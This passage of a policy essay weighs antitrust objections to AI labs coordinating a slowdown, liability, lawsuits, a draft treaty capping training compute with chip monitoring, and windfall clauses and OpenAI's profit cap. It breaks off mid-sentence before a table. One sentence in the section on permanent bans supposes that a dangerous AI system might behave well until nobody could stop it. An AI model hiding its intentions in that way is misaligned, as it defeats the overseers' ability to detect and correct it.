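Others on the left object to the person making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, and calls the current competition among a few unregulated companies a recipe for "the worst possible outcomes". But he argues that the industry should not police itself, and he notes that Anthropic is currently winning. The company was preparing to go public, had just reported two profitable quarters and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market.

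If a leading lab and a faster-improving rival slow down equally, the leader stays ahead for longer. Suppose the leader scores 120 on some measure of capability and gains 10 points every six months, while the rival scores 100 and gains 14. The rival catches up in two and a half years, or in five if both go at half speed. The halt that the 2023 letter proposed would have shortened the leader's time ahead. Karpf's suspicion therefore fits the pacing proposal better than Demarty's fitted that letter.

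Some of the companies also own stakes in others, which the antimonopoly left has long treated as a warning sign. Microsoft has about 27 percent of OpenAI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Google's parent company also holds a stake in Anthropic, so it competes with a company whose profits it shares. An owner with money in two rivals gains less from competition between them. These stakes give regulators a reason to look harder at any agreement that would slow both rivals, though they don't prove a conspiracy.

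Many critics prefer liability to coordination. If companies had to pay for the harm that their models cause, they would have a reason to be careful even without an agreement. The idea appears on both the left and the right. Khan pointed to the law on defective products, and Townhall complained that Amodei does not mention product liability in his essay, though it would cost a large company more as its products do more harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI safety, wants strict and perhaps even criminal liability when an AI does something that would be a crime for a person, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. He also names an antitrust waiver as the easiest first step, so he sees liability and coordination as compatible.

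Liability works well for ordinary harms but badly for the largest ones, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. In the table, a lab that races while its rival slows earns an extra 200. Suppose its racing adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster that costs other people 100,000. The expected harm is 1,000, so a lab that had to pay for all of it would slow down. But a lab worth only 5,000 would expect to pay just 50, so it would race. This is why many safety advocates do not think liability is enough, though criminal penalties would reach executives whose company could not pay.

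Some activists want to block the funding instead. On 9 November protesters gathered at Anthropic's Manhattan offices to oppose its plan to sell shares to the public, which could value the company at about $1.4 trillion. The police arrested five people who had blocked an entrance. The groups involved, including Climate Defenders and New York Communities for Change, were mainly worried that the AI boom could end in an economic crash. The share sale also matters for the profit objection, because Anthropic's executives will then answer to investors who paid for fast growth, and a voluntary slowdown may become harder to defend.

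Three days later the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in a California state court. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's computers and other property, and they want a judge to stop the five from developing or releasing new models. The subscribers in the Buist case, by contrast, complain that the labs agreed to go slower. Both suits could succeed, because a company that obeys a court order has not conspired with anyone. The labs would then have to stop under a court order but could not agree among themselves to slow down.

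### The same charge from the right

Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was as suspicious as his predecessor. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for "barriers to entry" to protect themselves. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He also said the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, told the labs to stop pretending they needed to suspend antitrust law so they could "form a cartel".

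Smaller competitors also objected. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposed letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under a waiver. Cohere would stand to lose if the largest labs wrote rules to suit themselves, so Gomez has a commercial interest in his position.

The American Conservative supports the charge with two historical examples. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed that industries organize into trade associations to keep prices high. His plan applied only to firms with at least 50 employees, and it helped shape the National Recovery Administration. Railroads lobbied for rules requiring companies to publish their rates. These rules, which sound like a protection for customers, also let each railroad see whether another was secretly offering discounts, which had been the usual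 way of cheating on the cartel.

The railroad example is the stronger of the two, because Amodei's embedded evaluators would do a similar job. But any agreement to restrain competition, good or bad, needs a way to catch cheaters. Whether the evaluators would help a cartel depends on what they check and who sees the results. If they told the other labs how much computing power each had used, they would help enforce a limit on the pace of development that the labs had set themselves. Telling the government or the public that a lab had ignored its own safety rules would not help a cartel.

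Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. METR, the research group Amodei named as a suitable evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative points out that METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Those supervisors work for the government, so the comparison supports publicly employed evaluators better than ones the labs choose and pay.

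Critics of pacing differ most over the remedy, with those on the left asking for more government than Amodei and those on the right asking for less. Townhall and The American Conservative distrust the regulation as much as the exemption. Townhall warns that a new federal agency would take its advice from experts at nonprofits that Anthropic's investors fund, and recalls that the Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new major airline in 40 years. The American Conservative adds that Hugging Face had to use an open model to analyze the July attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked such work, and warns against leaving powerful tools with a few companies. On the left, Karpf wants strong public rules and objects to companies setting them, and Bernie Sanders has proposed a federal agency to police AI.

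### Sharing information and agreeing on speed

Both sides of the argument use "safety coordination" for very different kinds of conduct. American regulators drew a useful line in 2014, when they announced that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as signs of an intrusion and ways to block it. They distinguished this from sharing prices, costs, customers or business plans. Applied to AI, the line gives roughly this picture:

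| What rival labs do | Who decides each lab's speed? | Antitrust danger |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports, security flaws and defenses | Each lab | Low |
| Test models together for dangerous abilities | Each lab | Low, under the rule of reason |
| Agree on standards that models must meet before release | Partly the group | Depends on whom the standards shut out |
| Agree on release dates, training budgets or pace | The group | High |
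| Obey a speed limit set by law | The legislature | Little or none |

Kanter's remark is correct about the first two rows, which weakens the case for the narrow waiver for "safety conversations" that Amodei requests. If the labs want only to talk about dangers, the law probably allows it already. If they want to agree on pace, they would almost certainly need a broader exemption.

Felstead replies that lawful cooperation can still be too risky for a company's lawyers to approve. A lab may face years of litigation with triple damages, follow-on class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who can ignore federal policy. The Buist case supports him, since the subscribers sued six days after an essay and a few public posts. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already holding their talks without a waiver, so the fear of lawsuits had not stopped them.

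He also opposes a general exemption for the labs. He wants a narrow mechanism, with conditions that keep it from becoming "cover for ordinary collusion". The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented group at the other end of the political spectrum, proposed a similar test in a comment to the antitrust agencies. Its test depends on whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers by restricting output or innovation, not merely on whether competitors are coordinating. Joint safety research would pass such a test fairly easily, but a slowdown would fail because it restricts innovation.

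Sharing information can also harm competition. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives a group of organizations exclusive access to its Mythos model, which Anthropic describes as far ahead of anything public, to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members also exchange sensitive technical information. AI Central reports that an April 2026 analysis in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argued that the arrangement could violate section 1. Common safety tests can also harm competition, because a lab that helps set the pass mark influences when a competitor's model reaches the market. A good information-sharing scheme is open to anyone, and small labs need access to the shared information as much as the founders do.

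Amodei later responded by proposing legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The proposal has five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic would follow parts of the plan voluntarily in the meantime and had begun to work with embedded evaluators.

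A speed limit in a statute would avoid most of the antitrust problem, as Felstead argues, but the economics would hardly change. In the two-lab table, a statute that makes both labs slow down leaves each with 800, the same as a cartel would. So neither the labs' support for such a law nor their profit from it shows whether it serves the public. But a legislature, rather than the labs, would set the speed. It could weigh the customers' loss against the danger to everyone else, apply the limit to labs that never wanted it, and tax away some of the extra 400. The labs could do none of this through an agreement among themselves, though the SB 53 amendments suggest they may still have considerable influence over the law's terms.

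### Where the suit, the exemption and the guidance stand

The court in the Buist case has not decided whether an illegal agreement existed. In mid-November the judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the other defendants, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The White House Accord, signed eleven days after the subscribers sued, does not protect the companies from such claims, as Legal 500 notes. The government is encouraging the labs to meet and set standards while a federal court considers whether their earlier public statements broke the law.

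The proposed antitrust exemptions vary widely in scope. The narrowest is a bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had tried to attach an exemption to the annual defense bill, and Bloomberg's source said the Banks and Schiff text was already in it. The Banks and Schiff bill would protect cooperation that Kanter believes is already legal, so it would mostly give the companies more certainty.

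AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That weakens the defense that the industry wants only a narrow waiver for conversations. It doesn't show that every lab wants the broad exemption, since OpenAI has said it needs no waiver even for its talks with Anthropic and Google.

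Official guidance has lagged behind the companies' talks. In December 2024 the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on which kinds of collaboration between competitors were safe. The antitrust agencies opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026 and took comments until May, but had published no replacement by July. In September Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that the department was weighing guidance on AI safety and that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". He suggested, though, that existing law was flexible enough. New guidance modeled on the 2014 cybersecurity statement would help labs share information, but would probably leave an agreement on speed as legally risky as before.

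*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was still fighting over the defense bill at the start of December. If the bill passes without the exemption, the companies will have to try again in January, when Democrats will have a majority in both chambers. Several of the new committee chairs have already promised to investigate AI companies.

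## Treaties and laws that bind every developer

Safety advocates answer the cartel charge by arguing that a limit set by a government requires no agreement between labs, so there would be no conspiracy to prosecute, and no lab could opt out.

This answer is legally sound. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a California program that limited how many raisins growers could sell, including growers outside the voluntary cooperatives, because the Sherman Act does not cover what state governments do. But California limited sales to keep prices up, as a cartel does, so a government can make a limit legal without making it good for the public.

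### What a certain fine changes

A certain fine of more than 200 outweighs the extra profit from racing in the two-lab table. With a fine of 300 on any lab that races, the profits become:

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | A 800, B 800 | A 200, B 700 |
| **Lab A races** | A 700, B 200 | A 100, B 100 |

Each lab now earns 100 more by slowing, whatever its rival does, so both slow, nobody pays the fine and each earns 800. Neither lab has to trust the other or care about anything except money. This is a good reply to the claim that coordination must fail as long as the labs are run for profit, because the fine works through the profit motive.

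But a fine of 300 deters a lab from racing only if the chance of getting caught is above two in three. A fixed fine also deters less as the market grows. If every profit in the original table rose tenfold, racing would earn 2,000 more than slowing, and a lab would race and pay the 300. A fine set as a share of revenue would grow with the market. A lab that races alone takes in 1,600, so a fine of 12.5 percent cancels its advantage. If both labs race, each takes in 1,000, and canceling the advantage takes 20 percent. A fine above 20 percent of revenue therefore deters a lab from racing whether or not its rival races.

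### The draft agreement of November 2025

A government can only fine labs within its reach. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains a complete draft treaty to solve this problem. They start from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The paper adds that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. A 2026 conference version presents the draft as a practical form of the ban that the Future of Life Institute's Statement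 on Superintelligence had called for.

The treaty would prevent superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people went on using existing AI. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the computing instead:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² computing operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
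| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban would in effect stop all new frontier models. It starts at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ at which the California and Illinois laws apply. Some public models already exceed the ban's threshold, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

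#### Finding the chips

Governments can enforce such a limit only if they can see who is training which models. Training at this scale takes thousands of specialized chips, and very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

The draft would have governments track new chips from the factory onward. Within 120 days, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements at the declared sites would show whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. Operators would have to switch off any chips that the inspectors couldn't check.

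Sixteen H100s working at half capacity perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at the low precision that training can use, so they reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit of sixteen is a compromise that would let people outside the monitored sites train small models freely but make a forbidden one take too long to be worth trying.

This works only if training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After four years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need about 1.2 × 10²², and 16 chips could train it in nine days. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the threshold at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". Beyond it, governments would have to either give up or monitor ordinary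 computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

#### Banning research

The draft therefore also restricts research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training models across scattered sites, and designing better AI chips. Some of this research would continue under supervision, but governments would have to forbid funding, teaching and publishing the rest. Applied work in areas such as drug discovery would remain legal. Officials would interview people who used to work on the restricted topics and keep track of their jobs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how countries that don't trust each other could check such a ban, but leaves open which research a treaty should prohibit. Universities and companies would need to know which research is banned before they could comply.

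#### Enforcement between countries

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement, and each country would have a veto. A technical body under the council would supervise the chips and propose changes to the thresholds. Any member could ask for a surprise inspection, and once the council agreed, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours.

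Penalties would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence of a superintelligence project could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centers, even in a country that had never signed the treaty. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Such attacks are far harsher than a fine, but no world government exists to collect fines from states.

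*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China, with a result similar to the two-lab table. Both countries gain from a pause because they face less danger and spend less, yet each does better by advancing in secret. If one cheats, the other restarts its own development, but this threat deters cheating only if the other country would find out in time. Suppose a country needs four months to discover a secret project and another four to catch up. The pause holds if a secret lead takes a year to become decisive, but fails if it takes six months. Chip monitoring helps by shortening the time it takes to discover cheating.

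In August 2025 Scher and colleagues focused their draft treaty on training because they judged that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that if models became able to automate AI research, governments would have to control how people used them, which would be much more intrusive. A year later Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If he is right, a treaty signed now would need stricter controls on existing models than the 2025 draft proposes.

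It would also need a stronger argument than the book provides. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Yudkowsky and Soares argue far less fully for two of the claims a government would have to accept: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that countries must adopt it now. Scher and colleagues partly fill this gap by replying to people who would rather pause later, build defenses or let AI do the safety research. They mainly argue that each plan depends on something working that nobody can guarantee will work.

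### When the limit would end

The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods work, and governments can control misuse and run a cautious joint project. Leaders might also require progress on unemployment and concentrated power. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Even then, other countries could attack any project aimed at superintelligence.

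In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviews eight arms control and environmental agreements and finds that none defines what success would allow it to end. He proposes a five-year cap on computing, during which a new organization would draft conditions for raising the cap. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

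Finke's notice period is only four months, about the shortest time anyone has needed to build a frontier data center. He keeps it short so that members can respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. Scher and colleagues worry more that a member will leave in order to race. Finke concedes that an end date creates its own problem, because labs that expect the cap to lapse can spend the five years preparing for it.

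*Automation and Its Discontents*, by Sterri and Skjelbred, examines an argument by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that humanity may need a permanent ban on advanced AI research. Cappelen and his co-authors argue that safety work could make a final catastrophe more likely, because it prevents the small accidents that might persuade the public to support a ban. They suggest that it may be better to let those accidents happen and use them to win support for the ban.

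Sterri and Skjelbred share the aim but reject the method. They doubt that it is permissible to allow serious harm now for an uncertain benefit later, or that doing so would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch, a huge one might come too late, and a dangerous system might behave well until nobody could stop it.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rely on organized labor instead. If AI destroyed jobs quickly in many countries, unions there would share a grievance at the same time, and together they might force governments to adopt a ban and keep it. Sterri and Skjelbred insist that the ban should cover research, since a ban on deployment alone would let investors fund stronger systems in private and release them all at once when the ban ended.

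This strategy would harm workers. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion", and that safety advocates might therefore have reason to oppose policies, such as a basic income, that would ease the hardship. They call the strategy ethically dubious and warn that mass unemployment could produce an authoritarian backlash instead of a ban. They also acknowledge that people who had helped to speed up the layoffs would have little credibility with those who lost their jobs. Some advocates would have to push automation while others courted the unions, and the plan could fail if it became publicly known. Because the argument is now published, unions have good reason to be wary of allies who accept it. Still, a lasting ban needs many people who would fight to keep it, and organized workers are more likely to do that than the labs.

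### The industrial codes of 1933 to 1935

The best historical support for the left's suspicion of state-run coordination comes from the New Deal. The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933, which Gerard Swope and other leading businessmen helped draft, let trade associations write "codes of fair competition" for their own industries. Once the president approved a code, it had the force of law and was exempt from antitrust law. Codes could set prices as well as minimum wages and maximum hours, so a company that undercut its competitors might be breaking the law. The penalty worked like the fine in the two-lab table, but it was used to protect prices.

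The left of the time was divided as well. Senators Hugo Black and Burton Wheeler objected that suspending antitrust law would concentrate wealth. Senator Robert Wagner, a champion of the unions, replied that the codes would raise labor standards and eliminate child labor. The act also guaranteed workers the right to organize, and the program was popular with them. Historians now generally consider the program a failure, and they cite the monopolies it encouraged among the reasons.

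The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the codes in May 1935, in a case brought against the Schechter poultry company. It held that Congress had given away its power to make laws and had gone beyond its authority over interstate commerce, not that the codes were a cartel. A law that let AI labs write their own limits on how fast they develop AI, for the president to sign, would invite the same constitutional challenge.

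The precedent counts against some remedies more than others. In the treaty draft, governments set the limits, the labs have no seat on the council and nobody fixes prices. The White House Accord is closer to the codes, because the companies meet to set the standards and the text suggests that Congress might later turn its steps into law. The objection is to how a remedy is designed, and keeping the labs from writing the rules would answer it.

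Developers could still profit from the treaty even if they had no part in drafting it. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Under the treaty, their owners could continue to sell them, and nobody could train a new rival on the same scale. The treaty would also protect existing chipmakers, because importing the machines to make AI chips would require the consent of both the United States and China. The entrenchment objection is very strong here because the protection could last for decades. Governments could regulate model owners' prices or make them license their models to competitors without weakening the limit on training, but the draft includes neither measure.

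### Capture and the power to lift the limit

An agency that enforces a computing limit is harder for labs to capture than one that judges whether models are safe, because counting operations takes less expertise. AI Now complained that the safety institutes rely on the labs for such expertise. Labs could still influence the thresholds, which the technical body would have to revise as methods changed.

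The risk of capture is greatest when governments decide whether to lift the limit. Finke expects companies that want to develop AI faster to work hard at meeting the formal conditions, whether or not the danger has passed. He also warns that others may spend money to keep the agreement in place after AI has become safe. A lab might do this because, in the two-lab table, it earns 800 under the limit and 400 without it.

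Scher and colleagues would make the treaty hard to weaken by requiring the consent of every council member, so lobbying one government would not be enough. The same veto could keep the limit in place long after it had served its purpose. A tax would more directly remove the labs' financial reason to prolong the limit. If the government charged every lab 400 for as long as the limit lasted, each would keep 400 after slowing, the same as it would earn in an unrestricted race. With the fine of 300 still in force, a lab that raced alone would keep only 300, so slowing would remain the better choice. Better design could therefore address capture, though few legislatures would find such a tax easy to pass.

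### Security agencies and rival governments as referees

Chip monitoring gives more power to institutions that much of the left already distrusts. The draft relies on spy satellites, police, customs records, informants and the files about researchers. It would also allow lighter checks at sensitive sites such as military and intelligence data centers, so civilian companies and universities could face stricter monitoring than the agencies most able to misuse AI.

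Scher and colleagues admit that parts of their plan "could be misused for authoritarian abuse". They argue that the current path is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave that power with one to ten people. They propose narrow legal authority, shared control among countries and transparency as safeguards. Whistleblowers could also claim asylum abroad if their own government punished them for reporting a violation.

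The comparison with the current path persuades only people who think superintelligence could come fairly soon. A critic who thinks it is decades away would see the surveillance as a certain harm and the danger as remote. Scher and colleagues also note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, but civil libertarians object to much of that as well. Better safeguards would satisfy some of these critics, but not those who object in principle to letting the state decide what scientists may publish.

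Governments that want to win the race are also poorly suited to enforcing a treaty. Under the draft, a surprise inspection needs the agreement of the whole council, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory. Inspectors would always be present at declared sites, and Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence agencies as well, but a veto would do the most damage at secret sites. Denying a vote to the country under suspicion would fix the rule, if the two most powerful countries accepted the change. Another option Scher and colleagues mention is for each country to install switches that could permanently shut down the other's chips. They acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

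Some critics argue on principle that a state will always put power ahead of safety. Safety advocates can reply that the same suspicion applies to a publicly owned lab. If the government fined its own lab, the money would go back to the government, so the fine would deter very little. A public lab would need outside inspectors at least as much as a private one.

The socialist left's remaining objection is that even under a perfect limit, each lab's shareholders and managers would still decide what to build below the threshold. The draft treaty lets companies keep their chips under supervision. If the United States had to seize any, Scher and colleagues suggest using eminent domain, which lets the government take private property for public purposes but requires it to compensate the owners. They designed the treaty to stop superintelligence, and it could do that without changing who profits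 from the AI that remains. A socialist who sees private ownership as the source of the danger therefore has a reason to want more than a treaty, but not a reason to oppose one.

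## Windfall clauses, profit caps and benefit sharing

Even a treaty that stopped superintelligence would leave the profits from other AI with the labs' owners. Years before the treaty draft, people close to the labs had suggested ways to share those profits. Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. A profit cap limits what investors may earn, and the excess goes to a charity or the public. OpenAI adopted a profit cap in 2019 and gave it up in 2025.

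### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies sign a contract to donate part of any profit larger than almost any company has ever earned. They worked on the report at an Oxford research center for AI governance, and OpenAI was among its funders. They count profit as a windfall when it reaches about 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year, so the threshold rises as the world gets richer.

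The payments rise in brackets, like an income tax. The report's example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when an OECD forecast puts world output at $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
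| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$5,000 billion** | **$488.12 billion** |

The company gives away just under 10 percent of its profit and keeps about $4.5 trillion before tax. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so a company always keeps more by earning more. The 1 percent rate, which is close to what large American companies already give to charity, is meant to start small payments early. These would test the system and make it harder for a company to claim later that it never intended the contract to be binding.

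Almost no company would owe anything today. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second bracket, and Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06 percent of world output. OpenAI expects revenue of almost $105 billion next year, according to *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian article on Denar.mk that relays a report in The Information. World output is now above $110 trillion, so OpenAI would owe nothing even if all of that revenue were profit. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year.

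The amount donated under the schedule also depends heavily on one company winning. If a single company earned 5 percent of world output, it would donate about 0.81 percent of world output. Ten companies earning 0.5 percent each would have the same combined profit but would donate only 0.04 percent in total, about a twentieth as much. The clause therefore suits the natural monopoly that Narechania and Sitaraman expect much better than it suits a market with several strong labs. Lower thresholds would fix this but make the clause more expensive to sign.

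### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues think signing a windfall clause could be good business. It could win over customers and help a lab recruit researchers who care about the social effects of their work. It could also lower political risk, because governments "may be less likely to excessively tax or expropriate" a company that has promised to share.

The cost of signing looks small beforehand. Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit in 2060 and would then owe $488 billion every year after that. O'Keefe and colleagues reduce each future payment by 10 percent for every year of waiting and arrive at a present cost of about $649 million. The most generous corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead, gave about $414 million in the same dollars. (Their formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year. The usual way to discount at 10 percent is to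 divide by 1.1, which gives a cost of about $1.1 billion, or 2.6 times Gilead's gift.)

A large technology company can afford either figure, but only because it will probably never have to pay. If the chance of the windfall were 20 percent, the cost by the report's method would be about $13 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company with a clear prospect of windfall profits would be less likely to sign, which is why they called the project time-sensitive. Six years later, investors value the leading labs at around a trillion dollars, so signing would probably cost the labs more now than it would have then.

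Company law is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Directors have to act in the company's interests, and a shareholder might sue over a donation of hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when it was signed. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made $5.3 billion from the options, which would have been absurd pay for the head of such a small company, but nobody could have known that when Facebook granted them.

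The company would sign the contract with a "distributor", a body that receives the money and spends it on the public's behalf. If the company refused to pay, the distributor could sue. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a forum post by a law student, questions whether a court would order the company to keep its promise, since judges often prefer to award damages. It suggests that the company promise a special class of shares, which the distributor could not buy elsewhere, so that damages would be a poor substitute. O'Keefe and colleagues raise a more serious worry, that a company with profits on this scale might be powerful enough to find loopholes, wear down its opponents in court or bribe officials.

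### OpenAI's cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing, more than they could raise from donors, so they set up what OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company that investors could fund. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected lower limits for later investors. Returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company.

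Only OpenAI board members without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on payouts. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values to avoid a competitive race, even if OpenAI's investors earned little or nothing. In the announcement, OpenAI called its commitment to the mission legal and personal, and wrote that "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

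The first cap was 100 times the investment. As TechCrunch pointed out at the time, an investor who put in $10 million would reach it only after earning $1 billion. Demarty later remarked, based on the same multiple, that it was barely a cap. Microsoft was not part of the first round, Fortune (2019) reported, and later investors had different caps. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects public statements, these were negotiated with each investor. Altman said in 2021 that the cap had come down to a single-digit multiple, apparently for new investors.

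In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that OpenAI's profit caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate a cap would double in about four years and grow about sixfold in ten. An investor whose stake grew by less than 20 percent a year would never reach the cap. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when the forum post appeared.

OpenAI removed its profit cap on 28 October 2025, when its company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026) describes how the restructuring converted capped profit units into standard equity. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake worth about $130 billion, which implies the whole company was worth $500 billion. Anyone who had invested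 when OpenAI was worth $5 billion or less would have been approaching a hundredfold gain by then, though later share sales would have diluted it. So OpenAI removed the cap at roughly the time it might have started to cost its earliest backers money.

### The campaign over the restructuring

OpenAI originally planned to take control of the company away from the nonprofit. In 2025 a coalition of California charities and unions asked the state's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Former OpenAI employees, joined by Geoffrey Hinton and others, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to stop the plan. The two officials had a say because attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI operates in California and is incorporated in Delaware.

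In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. It also set up a temporary advisory board, which included the labor leader Dolores Huerta. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the board recommended that OpenAI give the nonprofit far more money and consult communities about how AI affects them. OpenAI did not have to follow the recommendations.

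The campaign saved the nonprofit's control of the company but not the limit on profits. Under the October agreement with the attorneys general, the foundation kept its power to appoint the company's directors. A safety committee under the foundation can halt the release of a model, and on safety and security questions the directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests. WTOP News reports that the deal also made it easier for investors and the company to profit from the technology.

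Control of a lab matters more for the AI race than a share of its profit, because a committee that can halt a release can slow OpenAI down and a charity that receives the excess profit cannot. But the committee binds only one lab. If it stopped OpenAI while a rival raced, OpenAI would earn the 200 shown for that position in the two-lab table.

Elon Musk also challenged the conversion in court and asked for as much as $150 billion. In spring 2026 a jury found for Altman because Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises.

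### What the foundation holds and gives

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held OpenAI equity worth $140.2 billion and rights to more shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes it the largest American charity by assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), citing the New York Times.

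The OpenAI Foundation has given away very little of its assets so far. Its 2025 grants came to about $41 million, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets. Of that, $40.5 million went to 208 nonprofits through a program for community organizations, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In October 2025 the foundation pledged $25 billion for health and what it calls AI resilience, without saying when it would spend the money. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion within a year, and by December it had approved that much and paid out several hundred million dollars.

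These figures are far above what the cap produced. OpenAI's old nonprofit spent $51 million in 2018, the year before the cap, and $3.3 million the year after. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million. OpenAI was losing money, so it had no excess profit to hand over.

Whether the public got a good deal in 2025 depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose, to invent some round numbers, that the caps limited all investors and staff to $500 billion in total. The charity's share under each arrangement would be:

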